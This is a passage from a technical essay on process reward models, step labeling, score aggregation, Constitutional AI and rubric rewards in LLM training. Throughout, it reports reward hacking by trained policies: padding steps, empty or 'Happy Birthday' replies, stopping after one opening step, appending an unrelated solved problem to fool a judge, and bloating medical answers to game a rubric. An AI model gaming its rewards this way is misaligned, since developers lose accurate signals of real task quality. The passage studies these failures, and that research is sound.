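The paper defines "neutral" in two ways. Its main text uses the word for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The labelling instructions use it for a step that is correct, reasonable and easy to verify but doesn't move the solution forward. A misleading step and one that makes no progress can therefore get the same label, though they seem to need different treatment.

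Lightman and colleagues put off deciding what a neutral step was worth until they had to score solutions. They could count it as positive or negative, and they could combine the step scores by multiplying them or by taking the lowest. To compare the options, they had the PRM pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and counted how often the chosen one had the right answer:

| | Product of step scores | Minimum step score |
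|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst options are four problems apart, which is too little to prefer one over another.

The choice may still be harmful in training. The model that wrote these solutions never trained against the PRM's scores, so those scores didn't affect how many neutral steps it wrote. The PRM only chose among finished solutions. In reinforcement learning, the policy can change the solutions it writes in response to the scores. If neutral steps count as positive and the scores add up, every harmless remark raises the total score, and the policy can avoid the risk of getting a difficult step wrong by putting it off. The first phase of labelling hints at this problem, because idle steps accumulated even though the procedure didn't reward them and just let them through when nothing better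 was available.

### Blame after the first error

Labeling every step requires a rule for the steps after the first mistake. *AutoPRM* marks them all incorrect. Uesato and colleagues arrived at the same labels by recording, after each step, whether all the steps *so far* are correct. Once one step is wrong, every later label is therefore "no" as well.

That makes the label true by definition, with no guess about the later steps, but the label no longer describes the step it is attached to. A PRM trained on it learns to detect whether an error has occurred so far. A sound step after the error gets the same label as another error, even if the model uses that step to notice and fix its mistake. If these labels served as rewards, they could discourage a model from correcting itself. PRM800K can't be used to settle how to score such recoveries, because labeling in its second phase stopped before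 any could occur.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, still penalize everything after the first mistake but no longer penalize the steps before it. Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), uses a PRM only to find the first wrong step in a response with a wrong answer, taken to be the first step that scores below 0.8. VPPO assigns 0.5 to tokens before that step, 0 to tokens from that step on, and 1 to all tokens of a response with a right answer. It then subtracts the group's average from these values to get the advantages.

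In the example with four attempts, half of C comes before its mistake, so C averages 0.25 and the group averages 0.5625. C's two sound steps now get an advantage of −0.06, while the rest of C and all of D get −0.56. For more capable models, Liu and colleagues raise negative values like −0.06 to zero. B's unsound step still gets the same +0.44 as A's sound steps, because VPPO doesn't look for mistakes in attempts that reach the right answer. VPPO therefore corrects the larger of the two errors that Xie and colleagues measured, the blame on sound steps in failed solutions, but not the other. It also lets the model learn when every attempt fails, as long as some get further than others.

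Failed attempts often contain correct steps worth keeping. Of 3,000 wrong responses, 88% started with at least one correct step, and the first mistake came about a third of the way through on average. Liu and colleagues also had a model continue from the correct openings of its failed attempts at problems from a 2025 competition. On 8 of the 30 problems, the model had failed all 32 original attempts but succeeded at least once when continuing from these openings. Some of those successes may have come from the extra tries alone, which weakens the evidence. Each opening got 32 continuations, so a problem with 32 failed attempts could have had up to 1,024 new tries.

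The training gains were modest. Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, VPPO beat GRPO by 1.7 points on one small Qwen model (35.4% against 33.7%), by 1.4 on a larger one and by 1.9 on one that had already had further training. Another method, which combined the average PRM score with the answer check and applied the result to the whole response, did worse than GRPO on all three. The PRM's errors may explain part of the poor results, but they also suggest that step scores are of limited use if training turns them back into a shared verdict.

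The first version of VPPO also had a loophole, because it rewarded everything before the mistake. The model learned to split its work into more and more steps. If a long step contains an error, none of it is rewarded, but if the model splits that step, the sound part before the error is. Liu and colleagues now leave the last stretch before the mistake unrewarded, making it as many tokens long as the prompt. This greatly reduced the splitting. They admit that this cut-off is unlikely to be the best one everywhere and that the method still depends on the model marking off its own steps.

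*BioPRM*, the checker for laboratory protocols, counts a step that follows an error as wrong only if that step has itself been marked as an error. This makes sense for protocols, where a wrong incubation temperature in the second step needn't affect the centrifuge speed in the fifth. Steps that need a missing material or condition have a separate category.

However, unmarked steps count as correct, and the labels aren't meant to cover everything an early error spoils. So this is also a default, and a lenient one, because a step that the error ruined can be labeled "correct". BioPRM detected 70% of the erroneous steps in its test set, but only 49% of those in the category for missing materials and conditions, which depends most on earlier steps. The test set is also a weak test of long chains of consequences, because its protocols have at most seven steps and only 32 of the 1,304 faulty ones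 contain more than one marked error. None of the experiments used BioPRM as the reward for training a model to write protocols.

No single rule suits both proofs and protocols. Later lines of a proof often use earlier ones, so it's often correct to assume that the lines after a mistake are wrong too, but many steps of a protocol don't depend on each other. The verdict on a later step should depend on whether it relies on the mistake, and you can't tell that just from knowing where the first mistake is.

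### Adding the step scores or taking the lowest

If training uses step scores as rewards, the rule for combining them determines whether extra steps increase the reward. Suppose a solution has three steps that a PRM scores at 0.9 each. The policy could add three filler steps that score 0.95 each, or it could skip the problem and write a single harmless remark that scores 0.99.

| | Three-step solution | With three idle steps | One harmless remark |
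|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.70 | 5.55 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Padding more than doubles the reward under the sum. It never raises the minimum, because an added step can only lower the lowest score or leave it unchanged. The product falls a little with every step that scores below 1, so it is slightly biased against longer solutions, as Lightman and colleagues note. The last column shows the drawback of both the minimum and the product, which is that a response with almost no content has almost nothing that can score badly.

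Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, saw both problems in reinforcement learning. They trained a PRM on PRM800K and used its scores to train Qwen models on mathematics. When they summed the scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the average benchmark score was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. In their example, the PRM scored opening remarks about how to approach a problem higher than the attempt to solve it, so the model learned to discuss the problem without solving it.

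With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates, and the average reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from answer checks alone. Every step up to the worst one receives the worst step's score, and later steps add nothing. The experiments used a softer version that gives low scores most of the weight. A lesser mistake after the worst step therefore lowers the reward little or not at all, much as PRM800K has no label for a second mistake.

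This also failed at update 270, roughly as the last column of the table suggests. The model began to give empty responses or irrelevant ones such as "Happy Birthday". The PRM scores from left to right, so it gives a pleasant remark a high score even when nothing follows it. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied only on the PRM. They added an answer check for about a tenth of the problems, which kept training stable and gave the best average, 53.3%. A small amount of inheritance fixed the problem because a verdict on the whole response can penalize a missing solution, which step scores can't do.

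Multiplying the PRM's step scores isn't safe either. When Agrawal and colleagues used the product as the only reward, a small model scored 31.2% on grade-school problems, compared with 71.1% with GRPO. A larger model lost almost nothing on the same test. On difficult prompts, responses from models trained this way averaged 0.51 from the PRM used for training but 0.03 from a different one, so much of the apparent improvement was probably specific to the first PRM.

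Agrawal and colleagues' own method, VeriGate, goes back to a sum, crediting each step with its own score and those of all later steps. It uses these sums, each compared with the group's average, only when every attempt in the group has failed. Otherwise it uses ordinary GRPO. The small model got 72.1% on the grade-school problems with VeriGate, and 67.7% when the PRM was used all the time. Padding could still be rewarded in groups where every attempt fails, but once one attempt succeeds, the answer check determines the reward again.

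The effect of leaving a step unjudged also depends on how the scores are combined. In a sum, counting a missing score as 0 doesn't change the total. If the scores are probabilities combined by product or minimum, a single 0 makes the result 0, so a missing score must be set to 1 to leave the result unchanged. A developer who switches from sums to minimums and keeps filling gaps with zeros has therefore switched from the zero default to the worst-case default, perhaps without noticing.

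## Estimating the missing judgment

The inferred default treats a missing label as a missing measurement, rather than copying a verdict from another part of the output. A step that no annotator reached is still either sound or unsound. Its wording, the steps before it and the outcomes of similar solutions are all evidence about which, and assigning a constant value makes no use of that evidence.

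Human step labels are the obvious training data for an estimator, but they are expensive, so much of the research since PRM800K has looked for cheaper substitutes. The quality of the estimates depends on what the substitute measures.

### Labeling a step by finishing the solution

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, labeled steps using only an answer key. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, they cut a solution off after the step, had a second model (the completer) finish it several times, and checked the final answer of each continuation, or rollout. The soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if any rollout does and 0 otherwise. They ran eight rollouts per step and trained their PRM on the hard labels.

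Suppose a solution has four steps, with an arithmetic slip in the third. With invented results, the labels might look like this:

| Cut after | The step itself | Correct endings out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Sound | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Step 2 | Sound | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Step 3 | Wrong | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Step 4 | Builds on the slip | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hard labels put the first error at step 4, one step late, because two completions corrected the mistake made in step 3. The soft label does drop at step 3, to 0.25, but a correct step in a difficult problem could just as easily get that value.

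Labeling these four steps took 32 rollouts, and long solutions need far more. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses fewer rollouts by doing a binary search. The search runs rollouts from the middle of the solution, moves to the first half if they all fail and to the second half if any succeeds, then repeats. A 16-step solution needs about four rounds of rollouts instead of 16. In the example, this search would also stop at step 4.

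The early results were encouraging. When Wang and colleagues used their PRM's scores as rewards, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on grade-school problems rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when they used an outcome reward model.

### Later success and present correctness

A rollout label estimates how likely a particular completer is to succeed from a given point. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is what a value function estimates, whereas a PRM is supposed to judge the current step itself. A wrong step can therefore get a good label if the completer later corrects it, and a right step can get a bad label if the completer later fails for another reason.

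Running more rollouts doesn't solve this. If a problem is so hard that the completer succeeds only 5% of the time from a sound step, all eight rollouts fail in 66% of cases, and the step gets the label "incorrect". With 64 rollouts, that happens in only 4% of cases. But if the completer also recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, that step gets the label "correct" in 34% of cases with eight rollouts and 96% with 64. More rollouts measure the chance of success more precisely, but they can't distinguish the two steps because that chance is the same for both.

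A stronger completer isn't a reliable remedy either. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels from seven completers with the human labels in PRM800K. Agreement ranged from 61% to 67%, and a general-purpose 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly worse than a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematical one. One possible reason is that a stronger model is better at recovering from a bad start.

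Two of their cases show how a PRM trained on such labels misjudges steps. In the first, a solution that needs the prime factors of 10101 treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM gave this step 88.9 out of 100. A completer can easily factor 481 later and still reach the right answer, so steps like this get good labels. In the second, a solution correctly converts a base-3 number to 23 in base 10, but the PRM gave that step only 40.3.

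Xie, Xu and colleagues repair the labels in two stages. First, a judge model reads each successful rollout and checks whether a later step explicitly corrects the step under test. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. Second, they train a PRM on the filtered labels and compare its scores with those labels. Where a score and its label differ by more than a threshold, they replace the label with the score, then train again. They lower the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 over three rounds.

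They tested the resulting PRMs on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step, if there was one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one. A PRM trained on the raw rollout labels scored 30.4. Filtering raised the score to 44.3, and the second stage raised it to 57.4, close to GPT-4o's 61.9.

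The second stage assumes that a large disagreement between PRM and label usually means a bad label. This is bold, because even the filtered labels matched the human ones only about 69% of the time for the completer used in training. It seems to have worked anyway, since the score rose with every round. The practical benefit was smaller. When the final PRM chose among eight solutions from a 14-billion-parameter model, 75.9% of its choices had the right answer, compared with 75.8% for taking the most common answer. Xie, Xu and colleagues did not use the PRM as a reward in training.

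### Rollouts, a model judge and people

A more direct way to estimate a judgment is to ask another model for one. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, labeled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with a 72-billion-parameter model as the judge. They also trained a PRM on PRM800K's human labels.

| Source of labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers when choosing from eight |
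|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach a right answer through flawed steps. A PRM that catches the flaw may reject the solution and lose a point on the second test, which checks only answers. On such solutions in ProcessBench, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels located the error 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on human labels. The differences in the last column are also small, and choosing the most common answer scored 66.2%, higher than all three PRMs. The second test is therefore weak evidence of whether a PRM can judge steps, though many developers had relied on it alone.

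Rollout scores also need a different rule for combining scores across steps. Multiplying makes sense if each score is the probability that a particular step is correct. But rollout scores all estimate the probability of the same event, reaching the right answer, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty several times. Zhang and colleagues got better results by using only the last step's score.

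To reduce the noise, they kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. Rollouts and judges make different mistakes, so a label that both support is more trustworthy than a label from either alone. The filtering removed about 60% of the data, yet the resulting PRM found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. A 7-billion-parameter PRM built this way from a larger dataset scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, well above the one trained on human labels.

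### Learning without step labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use neither step labels nor an answer key. They rely on what an ordinary language model already predicts about correctness. They take a solution and write a plus sign after every step before position $j$ and a minus sign after step $j$. The score for the claim that step $j$ is the first error is

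$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

where $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities that the language model gives to the two signs after step $t$. If the plus sign has a probability of 0.9 after the first step and the minus sign 0.7 after the second, the claim that the second step is the first error has a probability of 0.63.

Scoring solutions one at a time gives a fairly weak judge. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore put about 13 marked solutions into the same prompt, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones, and train a PRM to choose error positions that make the whole set score well. But the set can also score very high when every solution has the same mark, such as "no error", because the scoring model continues the pattern. To discourage this, they add a penalty when more than about three quarters of the marks, by weight, fall on "first step wrong" or "no error".

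The resulting PRM averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the same language model judging solutions separately. Zhang and colleagues got 56.5 from human labels, though with a different base model.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, do use the answer key, but no rollouts. They start from the principle that a solution fails if at least one of its steps is wrong. Their PRM gives each opening of a solution a probability $p_t$ of containing an error, and a weighted average combines these into a prediction for the whole solution:

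$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Training compares only $\hat{p}$ with the outcome. Suppose the four probabilities are 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Their average is 0.475 and their maximum is 0.9. The formula gives 0.61 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.85 with $\alpha = 0.2$, so a smaller $\alpha$ gives more weight to the parts most likely to be wrong. As with an outcome reward model, training on many solutions lowers the estimated probability of error for sound openings, because they also appear in successful solutions.

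When Jia and colleagues tried taking the maximum, which seems natural because one wrong step is enough to make a solution wrong, the PRM soon made meaningful predictions only at the end of each solution. The full text is enough to predict the outcome, so the PRM didn't need to learn about the earlier steps. The weighted average avoids this because every position keeps some weight.

Jia and colleagues prove that the optimal predictor under this training objective labels every opening correctly if $\alpha$ is small enough. The proof assumes that sound openings appear often enough in successful solutions. This assumption fails for problems the model never solves, because their sound openings appear only in failed solutions.

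With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for Math-Shepherd's labels on the same solutions. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 37.6. Neither PRM was trained on step labels, but Jia and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using one of ProcessBench's four parts, so the method still relied on some human judgments. Right answers reached through flawed steps remain a problem. In a separate test, Jia and colleagues based each solution's verdict on PRM800K's step labels instead of its answer, and the method nearly matched a PRM trained on the step labels themselves. This suggests that much of the remaining error comes from using the answer as the verdict, although the base model and the data also changed.

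### Labels from machine-checked proofs

A proof has no final answer to check, so neither rollouts nor the weakest-link method can label its steps in the usual way. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gets labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Claude models wrote each proof in a single pass, pairing every sentence with a formal step. They never saw Lean's response, because they might have fixed the mistakes the dataset was meant to capture. Sentences before the first failed formal step are labeled correct, and the rest are labeled incorrect. The dataset has 152,005 labeled steps from 10,634 proofs.

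Lean checks the formal step exactly, but the label on the sentence is inferred from the result. That inference is much safer when the step passes than when it fails, because a step can fail from a wrongly applied library lemma even though the mathematics is sound. A second model therefore sorts the failures and gets one attempt to repair those that are only syntax errors.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues checked the labels by having Claude Opus 5 judge proofs without seeing the labels. It disagreed with the label on only one of the 52 proofs labeled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect. They also had it judge the individual steps where proofs had failed. In the classes of error that concern the formal version, it rated 77% to 93% of the steps sound, so they removed all proofs that had failed for such reasons. In the two largest remaining classes, it rated 13 of 30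 steps sound. The judge could have missed some errors, but a large share of the remaining "incorrect" labels is probably wrong.

The labels are still useful. On four of five benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on LeanPRM beat one trained the same way on PRM800K. It won by 72.8 to 63.1 on Hard2Verify, a set of difficult proofs, but lost by 74.9 to 83.0 on ProcessBench. ProcessBench's short solutions resemble those in PRM800K, and this similarity may also have helped the human labels in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

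Hard rollout labels tend to mark wrong steps as correct when a completer can repair them, while Lean's labels tend to mark sound steps as wrong when they are awkward to formalize. If a developer used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs, the model could learn to favor arguments that translate easily into Lean. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest using the verifier as a reward model but have not yet done so.

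### Training against the estimates

An estimator's accuracy on a fixed set of solutions doesn't show how it will behave as a reward. Suppose it is right about 999 kinds of response and gives the thousandth kind full marks by mistake. On a sample with equal numbers of each kind, its error rate is 0.1%. But if the policy writes a response of the thousandth kind, the update makes that kind more likely, and after enough updates most of the policy's responses may be of that kind. The inferred default therefore encourages whatever the estimator overrates. Serious overrating is most likely on text unlike anything in the estimator's training data, where no human label corrected it.

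Gadetsky and colleagues tested this by training Qwen models against two PRMs. Both had the same base model and learned from the same PRM800K solutions, but one used the human labels and the other was unsupervised. The rewards followed Cheng and colleagues' minimum rule, which limits the gains from padding.

With the human-labeled PRM, a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model began to give empty or nearly empty replies after about 30 updates, and the PRM gave these a reward of about 0.65. With the unsupervised PRM, the same model lasted for about 100 updates, then learned to write one correct opening step and stop. When asked for a coefficient in the equation of a parabola through two given points, it replied that it would start by using the points, and received a reward of 0.98. Two Qwen models specialized in mathematics completed their training with the unsupervised PRM without collapsing,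 but both collapsed with the human-labeled PRM. The smaller one averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks after training with the unsupervised PRM, compared with 43.2% after training with answer checks.

PRM800K's annotators labeled steps in real attempts at problems, so a score for an empty reply is probably a guess far outside the data. This gap in the human labels may help explain why the score fails, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the unsupervised PRM had no human labels at all and held up better. Gadetsky and colleagues then used ordinary supervised training to build a third PRM from labels the unsupervised one had produced. With this PRM, the policy stopped giving empty replies and instead wrote its whole solution as one long step. The kind of exploit therefore seems to depend more on the pattern of the labels than on the training procedure. The researchers haven't established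 which feature of the human labels leads to empty replies.

Cheng and colleagues had kept such training stable by adding an answer check for a tenth of the problems. In these runs, adding the check didn't reliably help, and in one case training collapsed earlier with the check than without it.

Judges that write out their reasoning have weaknesses of their own. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a policy that appended an unrelated problem it had already solved. The reward model graded that problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real task fell to nearly zero. Preventing this required format rules, such as allowing nothing after the answer. Policies also split simple operations into many tiny steps when the average step score was part of the reward, and put everything into one step when the method divided the reward by the number of steps.

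*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model trained to write critiques. The model earned reward when its critiques resembled ones people had written, and a learned estimate supplied part of that reward. Late in training, this reward kept rising while the reward for reaching the right verdict fell, because the model was repeating identical critiques.

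### Updating the estimator or letting it abstain

One reply is that a developer can label some of the policy's latest outputs and retrain the estimator before an exploit spreads. *StepWiser* (2025) notes that step judges that learn from sparse signals, such as final answers, are easy to train alongside the policy. Jia and colleagues consider their method particularly suitable for such joint training because it needs no rollouts, but they leave testing this to future work.

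Updating the estimator would probably deal with empty replies, since they fail the answer check and the next version would learn to score them low. It would help less with flawed steps that lead to right answers, because the new labels would contain the same mistake. With rollout labels, the problem could grow during training. If the policy also serves as the completer and gets better at correcting itself, more of its wrong steps will receive good labels.

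*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) leaves the reward model fixed. One model searches for ways to exploit it, and a second learns to recognize these exploits from the reward model's internal activity. During RLHF, the second model suppresses the reward for responses that are probably exploits. The protection presumably depends on how well the exploits found in the search represent those the policy will discover.

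An estimator could also indicate uncertainty. In *FreePRM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) label every step right or wrong according to the final answer. Their PRM divides its probability between "right", "wrong" and a third option called the buffer. For a step labeled right, training requires only that "right" and the buffer add up to 1, so the PRM can use the buffer to indicate that a label may be wrong without being penalized. At first, it put all its probability in the buffer. Sun and colleagues fixed this by counting the buffer only some of the time, at random, and by not allowing it on the last step, where the outcome is the best evidence.

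FreePRM scored 53.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 28.9 for a PRM trained on rollout labels for the same dataset. Little of this gain seems to come from stating uncertainty. In tests with a fifth of the data, the randomly counted buffer raised the score from 28.5 to 34.3, and stronger training on the last step raised it to 49.1. The score fell to 41.7 when the data doubled, so individual results deserve some caution.

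Sun and colleagues used FreePRM to find errors and to choose among finished solutions. A developer using it in reinforcement learning would also have to decide how much reward an uncertain step earns. Counting the buffer as "right" would reward the policy for writing steps that the estimator can't assess, while counting it as "wrong" would reward the policy for avoiding those steps, even when they are sound.

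## What constitutional critiques and rubrics leave unmentioned

Developers can score mathematical steps with an answer key or a proof checker, but no answer key exists for kindness, honesty or good judgment. For these qualities, they often write down what they want in ordinary language and have a model apply it. The wording of that text determines which qualities go unjudged.

### Critique and revision

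Much of this work goes back to Anthropic, where Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to be harmless without any human labels for harm (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). Human guidance on harm came from a short list of principles, called the constitution, and a few worked examples. Each of the method's two stages used 16 principles, which Bai and colleagues admit they chose in an ad hoc way.

The critique stage starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which often complies with harmful requests. The model answers a prompt designed to elicit a harmful response, criticizes its answer under a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of criticism and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, with each round revising the previous answer under a newly drawn principle. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with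 the helpful model's answers to ordinary prompts.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" includes an example in which a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi. A draft response could recommend an app for this and falsely add that extra users never slow a network down.

| Part of the draft | Critique | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Use this app to log in | Invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal | Ask the neighbor to share the connection |
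| Extra users never slow a network down | Not mentioned | Kept, as a reason the neighbor might agree |

Fine-tuning on the revision $y$ for the prompt $x$ minimizes

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the revision before token $y_t$. Every token counts equally, as if each had an advantage of +1 in the policy gradient. The model therefore learns the false claim along with the good advice, and leaving the claim out of the critique has the same effect as approving it. This is an inherited default, because the claim benefits from the acceptance of the whole revision.

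A transcript in the paper shows how text carries over from one revision to the next. The prompt is a question about how to steal from a grocery store, and the first revision advises against it and suggests food banks. The second critique describes this response as perfect, and the second revision repeats it almost word for word. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though nothing in the prompt suggests a child, and the fourth revision no longer mentions that theft is illegal. The food banks appear in all four revisions, so the trained model imitates that suggestion four times. That does no harm here, but a false statement could have carried over in the same way.

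Revisions depend only partly on the critique. Bai and colleagues also had models revise their answers without one. Critiques clearly improved harmlessness scores for small models, but made only a slight difference for large ones. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. A likely reason is that the revision instruction in their example asks for the removal of all harmful content, so the model can remove a harmful passage that the critique missed. The claim about wifi speed is more likely to survive, because neither the critique nor the instruction gives the model a reason to check it.

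Each round of revision raised harmlessness scores, though most of the visible improvement came in the first. Scores for helpfulness, which the principles didn't cover, fell. Some of that fall was intended, since a model that refuses to help with a theft is less helpful to the person asking. The scores came from preference models, which are reward models trained on comparisons, and Bai and colleagues warn that these scores become less reliable at high values.

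### Comparing whole responses

In the comparison stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. Another model reads both, along with one randomly chosen principle, and gives a probability that each is better. These probabilities become the labels for a preference model, which also learns from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The preference model's scores are the reward for reinforcement learning.

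A preference label covers everything in the two responses being compared. Under one principle, the preferred response is the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. A warm response with a false claim may well be preferred to a curt, accurate one, and the label then applies to the false claim as well as the warmth. Averaging over many comparisons won't correct this if warm responses tend to contain more false claims.

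When the model comparing responses reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and training on them led to more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. In a standard preference model, a probability $p$ corresponds to a score difference of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 4.6 at 99% but 0.4 at 60%. The limit therefore reduces the reward for a false claim in the winning response, but it reduces the reward for warmth by the same factor, so the labels still don't distinguish between the two.

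With too much training, the models began adding reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to harmful prompts. The principles had left this out, and the omission could be fixed only after someone noticed it. Bai and colleagues then rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

### Can many principles fill the gaps?

Each critique uses only one principle, but there are many examples, so a quality that one critique does not mention may come up in another. How well this works depends on the stage.

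Suppose one of 16 principles covers false claims, and a critique under it always removes them. If each round draws one principle at random, the chance of drawing this one at least once in four rounds is $1 - (15/16)^4$, or about 23%. The training text includes the revisions from every round, so if the initial responses each contain a false claim, about 85% of the revisions would still contain it. Adding more prompts doesn't change that share, and a model that imitates the revisions learns from those that keep the claim as well as those that remove it.

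A rarely drawn principle is more useful in comparisons. Suppose two responses are identical except that one contains the false claim. If one principle always favors the accurate response and the other 15 favor neither, the accurate response wins 53% of the time. A preference model can learn this small edge from enough comparisons, and reinforcement learning can amplify it. But if two of the other principles always favor the claim, perhaps because it sounds reassuring, the accurate response wins only 47% of the time and training favors the false claim.

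Sampling among the principles doesn't help with a quality that none of them covers. Even a principle about accuracy would do little about a false claim if the model applying it treated the claim as true. Bai and colleagues wrote only principles about harmlessness, and many of the critique principles were quite similar. They found that using more principles didn't noticeably change how harmless the revisions were, but their test couldn't have detected improvements in anything else. They expected more principles to make responses more varied, which would help the later reinforcement learning, but didn't measure this.

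### Rubrics and weights of zero

A rubric removes the random draw, because a judge checks each response against every criterion on the list. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to turn the results into a reward. Explicit aggregation judges each criterion separately and adds up the verdicts. If $s_i$ is 1 when a response meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is that criterion's weight, then with positive weights the reward is

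$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Implicit aggregation gives the judge the whole rubric and asks for one overall score. Under the weighted sum, unlisted qualities get the zero default.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide and the rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, another adds an accurate but irrelevant remark about acids, and both get full marks.

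They also derive a limit on how much such omissions can distort training. Suppose the true quality of a response is a weighted sum over listed and unlisted criteria. If $g_U$ is the policy gradient under the true quality and $g_R$ the one under the rubric, then

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unlisted}} |w_i|$$

The maximum possible error in the update grows with the total weight of the unlisted criteria, but the actual error may be much smaller. An unlisted quality that is the same in every response causes no error, like the constant scores in the example with X and Y.

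### Listed and unlisted qualities during training

In the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the untrained one. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but three qualities the rubric did not list fell: factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted 12,956 rubric items by what they asked the judge to check. Items that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, had 90.2% of the weight, and items that require verified correctness or the absence of something had 8.6%. During training, the share of presence items that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can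 go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on a rebalanced rubric, so the link between this imbalance and the decline in quality is a correlation.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the addition instead. It trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics and evaluates it on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the model's score on case-specific criteria, the kind of score developers usually report. Appropriateness is its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and never used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The rewards in the middle rows of the table used the same criteria, word for word.

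| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The weighted sum let the model make up for a missed decision by adding easy material. It answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. A test on the untrained model's answers had already shown this incentive. Naming an extra medical item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

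The groups in the table make this kind of compensation harder, because a group earns nothing unless the response meets all of its criteria. A failure clause also cancels a group's credit under a stated condition, such as when the response delays urgent care. Removing the clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

These results show that how criteria are combined matters, but they don't rule out harm from what the criteria omit. The overall score recovered only 38% of the lost appropriateness, and none of the rewards returned the model to its starting level. A judge giving an overall score can also mark a response down for a fault that no criterion mentions, so the overall score's advantage may come partly from covering those omissions. The grouped criteria leave less room for this, so they are better evidence that adding up scores is itself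 harmful.

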